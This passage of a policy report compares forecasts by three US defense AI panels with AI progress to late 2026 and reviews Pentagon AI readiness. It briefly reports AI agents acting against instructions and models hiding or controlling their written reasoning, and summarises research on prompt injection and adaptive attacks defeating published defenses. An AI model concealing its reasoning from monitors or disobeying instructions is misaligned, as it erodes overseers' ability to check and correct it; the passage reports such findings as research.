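Congress let the chair and the senior minority member of each of six committees choose one commissioner, which balanced the commission by party but not by commercial interest. Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore each worked for a different large seller of cloud computing, and the commission urged the Pentagon to build a shared cloud-based digital system. McFarland sat on the board of SAIC, a defense contractor, and advised Raytheon's missile business. Schmidt had left his executive post at Google but was still a technical adviser to its parent company, Alphabet, when the commission chose him to lead it, according to Inside Defense's *Former Google CEO selected to lead National Security Commission on AI*.

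The National Security Commission on AI was therefore open to a charge of conflict of interest, because members whose companies would profit from government spending on AI told the government to spend far more on it. Schmidt and colleagues described the commissioners in their testimony as a "diverse group", which was true of their professions but does not answer the charge. A better answer is that people who run cloud services know what the Pentagon lacks. Disclosure rules also applied, and records that EPIC obtained show that Schmidt filed a 38-page ethics form. Filing it does not show whether his holdings affected his judgment.

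One way to test the charge is to check whether people with less to gain gave the same advice. In 2017, JASON's scholars had told the Pentagon to give its researchers central access to large-scale computing, so the commission's advice on shared computing had support from outside the cloud industry. The commission's request for $40 billion a year in research funding had no such support from either earlier panel, so the commissioners' interests are a stronger reason for caution about that request.

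In a May 2019 email in NSCAI's *Memos Status Reports* (2020), the executive director, Yll Bajraktari, introduced eight new full-time employees. Seven had come from government, including two from the offices of the country's top two military officers, and the eighth had just finished a degree on AI and ethics.

### The same people, again

Several people took part in more than one panel's work.

| Person | Defense Science Board | JASON | NSCAI |
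|---|---|---|---|
| Lynne Parker | Briefer, February 2015 | Briefer, June 2016 | Briefer, June 2019 |
| Robert Work | Briefer, March 2015 | | Vice chair |
| Steve Chien | Briefer, April 2015 | | Commissioner |
| Brian Sadler, Army Research Laboratory | Government adviser | Briefer, June 2016 | |
| Marc Steinberg, Office of Naval Research | Government adviser | Briefer, June 2016 | |
| Paul Scharre, Center for a New American Security | Briefer, February 2015 | | Expert lead of a working group |
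| Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley | | Briefer, July 2016 | Session participant, May 2019 |

Parker, whose first name the Board misspelled, is the only person in the table connected to all three panels. She spoke to the first two as an official of the National Science Foundation, which funds university research. By 2019 she was the White House science office's assistant director for AI. NSCAI's *Working Group Agendas* (2020) lists her as opening a session on federal research spending. A month before that session, the commission's staff had sent the commissioners a list of priorities that her office suggested for them.

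Work's case matters more because he briefed the Board as deputy secretary of the department it was examining, then helped lead a commission that reached a similar conclusion about the department's slowness. According to a biography from the Special Competitive Studies Project, Bajraktari had earlier worked for him and then for H.R. McMaster, an Army general who had also briefed the Board. Work had also run Scharre's think tank before he became deputy secretary, and he later returned there as a senior fellow.

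The panels also had institutional links. Ford, the NSCAI commissioner, began a two-year term on the Defense Science Board in 2012, and a colleague from his institute was a member of the autonomy study. MITRE supplied two of that study's members and managed JASON. It also hosted an NSCAI working group in April 2019 and gave the commission a report on China's AI development.

Because of this overlap, the three panels' shared complaint that the government was poorly prepared for AI does not count as three independent findings. The overlap is most serious between the Board and NSCAI, which both relied heavily on the experience of defense officials. Only three of JASON's seventeen briefers also appear on the Board's lists, and JASON supported its doubts about verifying neural networks with published experiments that anyone could repeat. Its agreement with the Board that testing was weak is therefore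 better evidence than the Board's agreement with NSCAI that buying was slow. The overlap does not make the shared complaint false.

### Whom NSCAI heard

EPIC counted more than 100 briefings in NSCAI's first year. The earliest ones that can be traced through the agendas came from the government. On April 26, 2019, a working group on military and intelligence uses of AI met for a day of mostly classified sessions, and every listed speaker came from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or the commission itself. The group heard from Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and from the deputy director of DARPA.

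Another working group spent May 7 at the Pentagon studying China. It heard from the National Security Council, the FBI and intelligence officials, and from Scharre and Gregory Allen, who was moving between Scharre's think tank and Shanahan's center. The day's reading included Scharre's article "Killer Apps: The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race", so the commissioners received at least one warning against the competition they later supported.

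On the same day, a third group met in Santa Clara, California, to discuss the Pentagon's relations with Silicon Valley. According to NSCAI's *Working Group Materials* (2020), the participants included Trae Stephens of the weapons company Anduril, Anthony Robbins of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Tom Siebel of C3 IoT, an AI software company. The organizers asked what hindered cooperation with the Pentagon. Companies that want government customers can answer that question well, but they have little reason to recommend that the government buy less.

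The released summaries usually name the organizations that gave briefings but redact what they said. For the China meeting, the commission withheld all the "key themes". Its files therefore show who had access to the commissioners, but seldom whether anybody changed a commissioner's mind.

### Researchers concerned with AI risk

The two think tank speakers who briefed the Defense Science Board, Scharre and Peter Singer, studied the future of warfare. None of the board's briefers was known mainly for work on the dangers of advanced AI.

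Russell spoke to JASON about "Prospects for General Intelligence" on the last day of its briefings. He and two other briefers had signed the 2015 open letter on AI's pitfalls. JASON did not publish the talks, and its report does not show whether Russell raised the risks of general intelligence or how the members responded.

Russell is also on the agenda of the Santa Clara meeting. He shared a 90-minute session with Stephens and a speaker, whose name the commission blacked out, from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in a movement that has paid much attention to AI risk. The session's topic, however, was how the Pentagon could cooperate better on AI, with no mention of losing control of it. The agenda lists two commissioners, Clyburn and Chien, and a stand-in for Jassy. Within a week the commission had disbanded the working group and handed its subject to the staff.

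Two commissioners had closer connections to the field. A December 2018 draft biography of Matheny in NSCAI's *Organizational Documents* (2020) says his work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute "focused on existential risks". The biography in the final report mentions Oxford but not the institute or the risks, though this may just be the result of editing. Horvitz had founded the One Hundred Year Study on AI, the Stanford project whose 2016 report JASON cited when it dismissed the idea of an imminent threat. He had also worked on AI's effects on society, including questions of ethics and safety.

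Matheny and Horvitz were both in a position to raise long-term risks, but neither was assigned to study them. Matheny led the group on international cooperation and competition, and Horvitz worked on research funding. Two ethicists at the Applied Physics Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University advised a separate staff project on ethics and responsible use. Researchers concerned with AI risk had some access to JASON and NSCAI, and one of them had a vote on the commission, but the records show no session on the risk itself.

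### Absent laboratories

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the laboratories that later led the development of general AI systems, do not appear on any of the panels' lists. The Board could not have heard from OpenAI, because it had stopped collecting evidence before OpenAI was announced in December 2015. DeepMind already belonged to Google by then. JASON wrote about DeepMind's game-playing programs, but its only briefer from Google was Norvig.

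NSCAI had less excuse, since both laboratories were prominent by 2019. Its members included executives from companies with a stake in the laboratories. Moore worked for Google, and Horvitz for Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. The agendas for April to June 2019 name nobody from either laboratory. OpenAI appears in the staff's files because its policy director, Jack Clark, testified at a House hearing on faked videos, which the staff summarized for the commission. Many names are blacked out and many briefings are unlisted, so somebody from the laboratories may well have spoken to the commission at another time.

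The absence of people training the largest models mattered most for judging technical pace, because they could have described results that had not yet appeared in journals. They would also have had a commercial interest in predicting rapid progress, so a panel would have needed other researchers to check their claims.

### The open-records lawsuit

In its first year of meetings, the full NSCAI met five times between March 2019 and January 2020 without admitting the public or announcing the meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. After the July 2019 session, C4ISRNET's *National Security Commission on AI meets again* (2019) criticized the commission's press release for giving no specifics about its briefings or assessments, and noted that the first report had been due that February.

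EPIC had begun asking for records and access to meetings in February 2019. In September it sued the commission, Schmidt and the Pentagon under two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's existing records, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers as they go.

The government replied that the commission was not an agency under the first law. In October, Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order immediate disclosure, but on December 3 he rejected the government's argument. The government then argued that a body covered by the first law could not also be covered by the second. The judge rejected that too in June 2020, calling the two sets of duties "complementary, not conflicting". By then NSCAI had published its first interim report and the first of its quarterly recommendations.

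The commission handed over records in batches from January 2020 and held its later full meetings in public. The two sides settled in July 2021, four months after the final report, and the court dismissed the case, as Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported.

EPIC used the new openness to press for legal limits on the government's use of AI. The final report adopted some ideas EPIC welcomed, such as mandatory risk assessments and an independent auditor for AI systems. It proposed a task force to study legal restrictions rather than recommending that Congress enact the binding limits EPIC wanted.

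## The technical expectations compared with AI since 2016

Few of the panels' technical statements came with dates, so scoring them takes some interpretation. The table below compares each statement, taken in its ordinary sense, with AI as of early December 2026. For statements that only described the technology of their day, the verdict covers whether the description was accurate and whether it still holds. A statement counts as too vague if almost any outcome would have fitted it. The commission's statements come from its March 2021 report, a draft it wrote that January, and its *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter on reliability and testing.

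| Statement | Panel and date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose reasoning is a long-term prospect, transparent decision logic a near-term one | Defense Science Board, 2016 | Broad reasoning arrived first | Wrong order |
| Natural language processing is near term | Defense Science Board, 2016 | It arrived | Right |
| Provably correct emergent behavior is near term | Defense Science Board, 2016 | Proofs exist only for simple groups | Too vague |
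| Cars that drive themselves in limited circumstances may be on the road in large numbers by 2017 | Defense Science Board, 2016, citing a consultancy | The first car that let its driver look away came out in 2021 | Wrong |
| Deep learning may affect AGI only modestly | JASON, 2017 | Deep learning produced the most general systems so far | Wrong |
| Deep learning will probably become a building block in hybrids | JASON, 2017 | Large networks do most of the work, often with conventional tools | Too vague |
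| Other methods can replace labeled data only in special cases | JASON, 2017 | Language models learn mostly from unlabeled text | True in 2016, since overtaken |
| Researchers size networks to train within two weeks on 8 to 16 GPUs | JASON, 2017 | Google was already using 96 | True of ordinary research, not of the largest projects |
| Most gains in chips will come from design, not finer manufacturing | JASON, 2017 | They did | Right |
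| GPUs will nearly match specialized chips for training | JASON, 2017 | GPUs took over features of specialized chips | Mostly right |
| Policy limits self-driving cars more than technology does | JASON, 2017 | Years of technical work followed in states that welcomed the cars | Wrong |
| Military ground vehicles need at least a decade of work | JASON, 2017 | Army programs were still at the prototype stage years later | Holding, with a month to run |
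| Deep learning is weak on the "ilities", perhaps intrinsically | JASON, 2017 | The weakness persists in much more capable systems | Right about the weakness; the cause is unsettled |
| Breakthroughs in general AI are "decades away" | NSCAI draft, January 2021 | Very broad abilities arrived within six years | Much too slow |
| No slowdown in AI is in sight | NSCAI, March 2021 | Progress sped up | Right |
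| AI is often brittle and needs a new type of testing | NSCAI, March 2021 | Both remain true | Right |

### Reasoning before transparency

The Defense Science Board expected machines to explain their decisions before they could reason broadly, but broad reasoning came first. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning across many disciplines, on which the best model scored 8 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 74.2 percent on the same test for a model that could use tools. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would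 you ruin your career?"* (2026).

An exam and a proof test only a fairly narrow range of reasoning, but leading models also write software, translate, and recognize from a photograph that a man is changing a truck's tire. AI has therefore largely achieved skills transfer and scene understanding, which the Board had also put in its long-term column.

AI still lacks transparent decision logic. The closest equivalent is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which a supervisor can read. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to.

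Another near-term entry in the Board's table was "explicit and testable knowledge representation", which would let an engineer look up the information a machine holds and check it. The leading models instead store information across billions of weights, and the usual way to find out whether a model contains a particular fact is to prompt it and check the answer.

The Board's expectation of provably correct group behavior is harder to score because its meaning is unclear. By 2016 mathematicians could already prove that idealized vehicles following a few simple rules would settle into a flock, so the expectation had already been met if the Board meant something like that. The Board may instead have meant groups of machines that reason and plan. Nobody has such a proof for those, and AI agents sometimes act against their instructions, both alone and in groups.

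The Board seems to have assumed that engineers would build reasoning out of parts they understood. Transparency would then come early and take little effort, because the people who wrote the logic could read it. Deep learning instead produced systems that could reason without providing an explanation of how they did it. The Board also expected, oddly, that machines would reason about values and culture before they could manage inference, but language models learned both from the same training.

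### Deep learning and general intelligence

JASON understood deep learning much better than the Board did, but misjudged where it would lead. Most of what it wrote about AGI described the research of 2016, but one remark in its introduction suggested that the technologies behind the "golden age" of AI "may impact AGI only modestly".

This forecast is weak because of the word "may", but it pointed in the wrong direction. Today's general-purpose models are deep neural networks, and developers still train them by back-propagation, the method JASON derived in its appendix. The transformer replaced the kind of language network JASON's members knew, and the scale grew enormously, but developers did not first need a separate science of general intelligence.

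These models do not meet the definition of AGI that JASON borrowed, which covers every intellectual task. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They are still far more general than any system JASON saw, and they came from the technology that JASON expected to matter little.

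JASON was more accurate about which fields would not advance rapidly. Its list included systems that encoded experts' judgment in rules, vision systems based on physics, reasoning by direct computation on symbols, and software modeled on biological thought. None of these produced the general systems of the 2020s. A footnote exempted one use of symbolic methods, the formal checking of software and hardware, which JASON called "a lively and important sub-field". A similar kind of checking has since become important to AI mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed a day later, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

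A model that finds proofs, paired with a program that checks them, is a hybrid in a fairly strict sense, and it resembles JASON's suggestion that conventional software should supervise neural networks. But the network finds the proof and can write it without the checker. People could cite this example as evidence that either hybrids or large networks won, which is why JASON's forecast about hybrids is too vague to score.

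### Labeled data

In 2016 a network that recognized trucks usually needed thousands of pictures that people had labeled "truck". JASON called the lack of such data perhaps the biggest obstacle to using deep learning for a particular purpose, and described several ways around it. Researchers could make altered copies of each picture. Five crops, two mirrorings, five warps, five exposures and five color settings would turn one image into 1,250. Researchers could also take a network trained on a large public collection, freeze most of its layers and retrain only the last few on a small set of their own pictures. JASON thought this would suit the Pentagon, which wanted to recognize different objects than other users did but could use the same basic detectors of edges and shapes.

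The second method anticipated how many organizations now use AI. They take a large model trained by someone else and adapt it to their own work. JASON did not foresee how much developers could do without labeled data. A model can learn by predicting the next word in ordinary text. The text itself supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to label it, and almost anything people have written can become training material. JASON described this training task but listed only "special cases" in which other methods could replace labeled data.

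NSCAI had less excuse for repeating the point four years later. A note in its introduction to AI listed the need for large amounts of labeled data among the limits of machine learning, along with an inability to generalize from one task to related ones. Two notes later, the commission cited a paper describing an exception, OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3. A few-shot learner can take on a new task after seeing a handful of examples in its instructions.

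The rule still partly holds in military work, because the internet has plenty of text but few radar images of an enemy's newest vehicle. JASON's advice to save and label the Pentagon's own data has held up better than its general statement about labels.

### Computing power

JASON's account of small GPU clusters was fair for most laboratories but already out of date for the largest projects. In September 2016, four months before JASON's report, Wu and colleagues published *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. Training the system's basic English-to-French model took about six days on 96 GPUs.

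The gap then widened quickly. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), of the research group Epoch AI, found that the compute used to train frontier AI models grows by a factor of four to five each year. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 20,000 times the top of JASON's range (10²¹). The single GPU in JASON's arithmetic, at 10¹³ operations a second, would have needed about 60,000 years to train it.

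JASON's rule would have allowed for this. If doubling both the network and the data quadruples the computation, seven such doublings multiply it by about 16,000. JASON applied the rule only up to what a small cluster could do in two weeks, while companies later bought thousands of chips and ran them for months.

JASON's forecasts about chips were among the best that any of the panels made. It expected most improvement to come from chip design and leaner networks, which matches a later breakdown by William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. In a 2023 talk, Dally said that a single GPU had become about 1,000 times faster at running neural networks over ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to shorter number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2 to skipping unnecessary connections, and only 2.5 to better manufacturing. Dally had an interest in praising Nvidia's designers, and JASON had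 cited several papers he co-wrote, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

GPUs also kept up with specialized chips for training, partly by becoming more specialized. In 2017 Nvidia began building units for matrix arithmetic into its GPUs. Google continued to train its models on chips it designed itself, so JASON went a little too far in expecting the gap to disappear almost entirely.

### The commission on general AI

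In its January 2021 draft, NSCAI wrote that breakthroughs toward more general AI were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". The draft carries less weight than the final report, but it shows what at least one commissioner or staff member expected eight months after the GPT-3 paper. Taken literally, "decades" means 2041 or later. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave what Legg calls "Minimal AGI" a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Even if Legg is wrong, the commission greatly underestimated how soon models would gain the broad abilities they already have.

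In the same passage of the draft, the commission reported that researchers disagreed about whether general AI would need particular breakthroughs or whether the field would keep extending AI across several kinds of skill. The second view is closer to what happened, but the commission gave a timescale only for breakthroughs.

Its final report and draft both said that even the best AI lacked "commonsense reasoning", which the draft described as the ability to make assumptions about objects and people's intentions and so judge the likely results of an action. Answering JASON's question about whether a passerby would tip an accordionist requires this ability. The draft predicted that progress would come from better categories, structured catalogs of concepts and advances in language understanding, and most of it came from the advances in language understanding.

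### Driving

Driving is a good test of the panels' expectations because a self-driving car has to handle weather, roadworks and other people, and because the Board and JASON both made claims about driving that can be checked.

The forecast the Board borrowed from the Boston Consulting Group failed first. By 2017 people could buy cars that steered and braked on a freeway, but drivers had to keep watching the road. In March 2021 Honda released the first production car whose driver could legally look away, though only in slow traffic, and leased 100 of them in Japan. The forecast was right only if driver assistance counts as a car driving itself. The same passage projected a $42 billion market for autonomous vehicles in 2025. Nobody can check that figure without knowing which vehicles the consultants meant to count.

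JASON's claim that policy was the main obstacle was little more accurate. In August 2015 Arizona's governor ordered state agencies to support the testing and operation of self-driving vehicles. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, did not open fully driverless rides to the general public there until October 2020. Rules slowed the cars in other places, but the five-year delay in Arizona, one of the most welcoming states, suggests that engineering took most of the time. The Board's source had treated freeways as one of the easy cases, but Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, after years on city streets.

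By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, the company found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo chooses where its cars drive and has an interest in presenting them well, but the sample is very large, and a gap of that size would be hard to explain by choice of roads alone.

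On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

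In 2016 JASON gave roadworks as an example of what could confuse a self-driving car. The car can normally follow lane markings, it wrote, but recent construction may leave two sets, and the car must then work out which is old. JASON expected engineers to meet a great many more situations that were "only slightly unusual". That describes Waymo's position well ten years later. Its cars are safer than people on average, but they still make mistakes that few human drivers would.

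For an army, unusual cases matter more than the average. Waymo can suspend a service, and its cars can stop and get advice from a remote employee. A supply truck under fire with its radio jammed may be unable to stop or get advice. JASON thought the armed forces might accept somewhat lower safety standards than civilians but would probably need vehicles that could do more. It considered some form of driver assistance more likely than full autonomy.

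The Army tried something very close to JASON's convoy in its Leader-Follower program, which fitted cargo trucks with sensors and controls so that driverless trucks could follow a crewed one. In 2023 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, hired three companies to build self-driving prototypes of the same type of truck. In 2025 the Army canceled its Robotic Combat Vehicle, which soldiers would have controlled largely from another vehicle. Cost was among the reasons, so the cancellation is weak evidence about the software. JASON's decade ends in January 2027, and nothing in these programs suggests that JASON was too pessimistic.

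### The "ilities" ten years on

JASON's warning about reliability, verification and resistance to attack has held up better than its view of AGI. The network's confident labeling of a panda as a gibbon is roughly comparable to a language model giving a wrong answer when it should decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it found that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October the figure was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 percent for one version of Google's Gemini 4.

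That spread is evidence that the weakness isn't wholly intrinsic. If one developer can build a model that usually declines to guess, others probably can too, though their models may then get fewer questions right. The test also shows that more capable models aren't necessarily better at judging when to answer.

Doctored inputs remain a problem even for image classifiers, the systems JASON wrote about. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) tested a network on a standard collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object. It set a record, but classified only about 74 percent correctly when an attacker could alter every picture slightly. They estimated that people would level off near 90 percent, because some of the altered pictures are no longer recognizable.

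Attackers can also manipulate language models by hiding instructions in a document or phrasing a forbidden request so that the model complies. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defenses against such attacks. The original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defenses. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defense, as a military opponent would, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

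Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat it. CNA (2020), a research organization that advises the US Navy, had warned of this kind of brittleness in systems that play Go or the video game StarCraft II at superhuman levels. It wrote that the pace of AI was "accelerating exponentially" and in the same passage called the systems impenetrable. It added that explainable AI might prove as elusive as "explainable humans".

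In its chapter on confidence, the commission made the related point that it is hard to tell in advance where a system's competence ends. According to an NSCAI footnote, all intelligent systems, including people, have limits, but there is less science to explain why, when and how AI fails. OpenAI's figures for its research agents show that this is still true of much stronger systems. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, a difference a manager could not have predicted from descriptions of the tasks.

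JASON slightly overstated the difficulty of verification when it called a network's response to all possible inputs unknowable. One month after its report, Katz and colleagues published *Reluplex* (2017), a method for proving statements about every input within a given range. They used it on experimental collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with 300 hidden units. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. Such proofs work for small networks with a precisely stated task, but nobody can produce one for a large language model's behavior as a whole.

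AI mathematics avoids the difficulty because a computer can check each step of a proof without anyone knowing how the network produced it. Software has some of the same advantage, since engineers can test the code that a model writes. No such check exists for the judgment that a truck on a hillside belongs to the enemy. NSCAI's question, "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?", is therefore much easier to answer for proofs than for target identification, and its call for an entirely new type of testing still applies.

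### Other forecasts of the time

The panels underestimated how general AI would become, as did most specialists. In the spring of 2016, while JASON was preparing for its briefings, Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. They expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, and ChatGPT could do that in 2022. Their median estimate for AI routinely proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, and choosing the theorems too, was about 43 years, or 2059. OpenAI's results of 2026 met at least the harder half of that description about three decades early. The median estimate for driving a truck better than a person was 2027, not far from JASON's minimum for military vehicles.

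But the same researchers gave a 10 percent chance that machines would surpass people at everything by 2025. They were too optimistic about that date, but a one-in-ten chance of such a change within nine years would have been a strong reason for a defense department to prepare. JASON's report came out four months before the survey, but JASON could have asked its briefers for their odds and published its own estimate.

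Some people expected faster progress. In a blog post at the end of 2011, Shane Legg centered a forecast for human-level AI on about 2028. This view was available in 2016 from people building the systems JASON wrote about, but none of JASON's briefers came from Legg's company. Legg's forecast may turn out to be right, but that wouldn't prove he had a better method, since many people have predicted AGI and most of their dates have passed without it arriving.

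NSCAI had more evidence by 2021, but its draft still matched prevailing expectations. When Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers again in 2022, the even-odds date was almost unchanged at 2060. A year later it had moved to 2047. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, recalled in 2025 that when the European Union negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050".

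Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after ChatGPT. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of recent predictions. Superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. The panels were predicting much further ahead with far weaker evidence, so their mistakes look fairly ordinary.

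JASON can also be defended on the grounds that it was describing AI in 2016 rather than predicting its state in 2026. It qualified its findings on labeled data and verification with words such as "today" and "at present". Its sponsor had asked whether the breakthroughs already existed, and they did not. JASON also told the Pentagon to employ people who could follow the field, which was sensible advice from a group that knew its description would become outdated.

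The defense works for most entries in the table, but not for the advice on funding. A recommendation to keep the AGI portfolio "modest" concerns future spending, so it depends on some view of what the funded research might find. JASON never asked how soon someone might collect enough data to build a system that could discuss the accordionist's tips, or what else that system could do.

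## The readiness deadline compared with the Pentagon's record

The Pentagon was not AI-ready at the end of 2025. NSCAI had wanted a force with widespread digital literacy and the computing resources to use AI throughout its work. By the deadline, the department had faster buying rules and a new AI platform, but it could not count its own AI specialists and had recently cut its main testing office by at least half. The commission did not say how to measure most of its conditions, so the verdicts in the table below rest partly on judgment. The last row covers testing, which the commission treated in a separate chapter.

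| Condition | Position at the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Shared commercial cloud since 2022; an AI platform for the whole department, three weeks old | Partly met |
| Data | Scattered, poorly labeled and sometimes in the hands of vendors | Not met |
| Workforce | AI staff still uncounted | Not met |
| Acquisition | Faster procedures, only months old | Partly met |
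| Budget | $1.8 billion requested for AI in fiscal 2025, against a target of $8 billion | Not met |
| Leadership | A senior AI office, which had lost its independent rank in August | Partly met |
| Ways of fighting | A first version of a joint network; little doctrine for AI | Mostly unmet |
| Allies | Common NATO principles for using AI, which do not by themselves make systems compatible | Partly met |
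| Test and evaluation | A much smaller central test office | Went backward |

### The Pentagon's AI offices

When NSCAI reported in March 2021, the Pentagon's main AI office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was less than three years old. The center's director, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, thought culture and process were the biggest barriers to adoption, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that month. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not even finished its guidance on which offices were responsible for what in AI.

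In December 2021 the Pentagon created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and over the following months it folded the Center and several data and software teams into it. The Pentagon gave the new office the same rank as its research and information offices so that the new office could turn stalled prototypes into working tools, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* The office kept that rank until August 2025, when the deputy secretary put it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

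That move fits one of NSCAI's recommendations and conflicts with another. The commission wanted the head of research to have more say in what the forces require. But it had also pressed for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to report to the department's top leadership, and Congress responded by having it report to the deputy secretary. The new arrangement risks drawing an office meant to deliver finished software into research. Turnover hasn't helped either. Cameron Stanley, who took over in January 2026, is the office's fourth permanent head since 2022.

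NSCAI had also asked for a high-level steering committee. In the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set one up to consider where advanced AI is heading, including artificial general intelligence, which the commission's goals for 2025 did not include. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, thought sustained interest from even one or a few members of Congress could keep the committee from slipping down the department's list of priorities.

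### Counting the workforce

NSCAI had called the shortage of digital talent one of the greatest obstacles to meeting its deadline. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), requested by a House committee, later found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills. Officials had described AI roles and identified some relevant occupations, such as computer scientists, but they had not assigned anyone to enter those roles in the personnel databases or set a timetable for doing it. Without a count, the department could not tell how many specialists it lacked.

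All three of GAO's recommendations were still open in September 2025, although the Pentagon had partly addressed one by revising its personnel plan. The department's schedule extended past the commission's deadline. It planned to code the roles by September 2026 and finish assigning responsibility by March 2027, and it said it needed more money to do so. A 2023 memo required everyone to use common terms for AI, but the revised plan still used "innovation workforce" and "digital talent", which both include AI staff along with other people.

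Meanwhile, the department lost about 10 percent of its civilian employees in 2025 without consistently analyzing the effect on readiness, according to Lyskawa (2026), in *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts*. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, put the loss at roughly 8 percent. Some of the decline was already planned. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that 22 of 40 defense organizations had planned civilian cuts for at least one of the fiscal years 2023 to 2025. It is probably impossible to know how many of those who left worked on AI, because the department had never identified its AI workers.

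More has changed in training and careers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that lawmakers now oversee how the Pentagon manages and develops its AI talent as well as what it buys. In December 2025 the Army opened a career field for officers who specialize in AI, similar to what the commission wanted. But Congress had not by then founded the Digital Service Academy that the commission proposed.

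Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the shortages go beyond engineers. The department also needs contracting officers who can buy AI by usage instead of at a fixed price, and operators trained to notice when a fluent model makes something up. A newly hired engineer may wait most of a year for a security clearance before starting meaningful work. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned on AI risk, but the two argue for faster adoption backed by more staff and testing.

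### Cloud, data and GenAI.mil

The Pentagon came closest to the commission's goals in computing. In December 2022 it signed cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The armed forces needed a common way to buy computing at every level of secrecy, and the contracts gave them one. When NSCAI recommended a shared cloud, four of its commissioners worked for companies that sold cloud services, and those same four companies won the contracts, so the worry about conflicts of interest had a real basis.

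Access to the best commercial models came much later. On December 9, 2025, three weeks before the deadline year ended, the department launched GenAI.mil, a website where troops, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models, at first only Google's Gemini. Within about two months, the services adopted it as their preferred AI system. At the end of August 2026, the department announced the addition of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. This extended what Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, described as a push to bring AI deeper into everyday military work.

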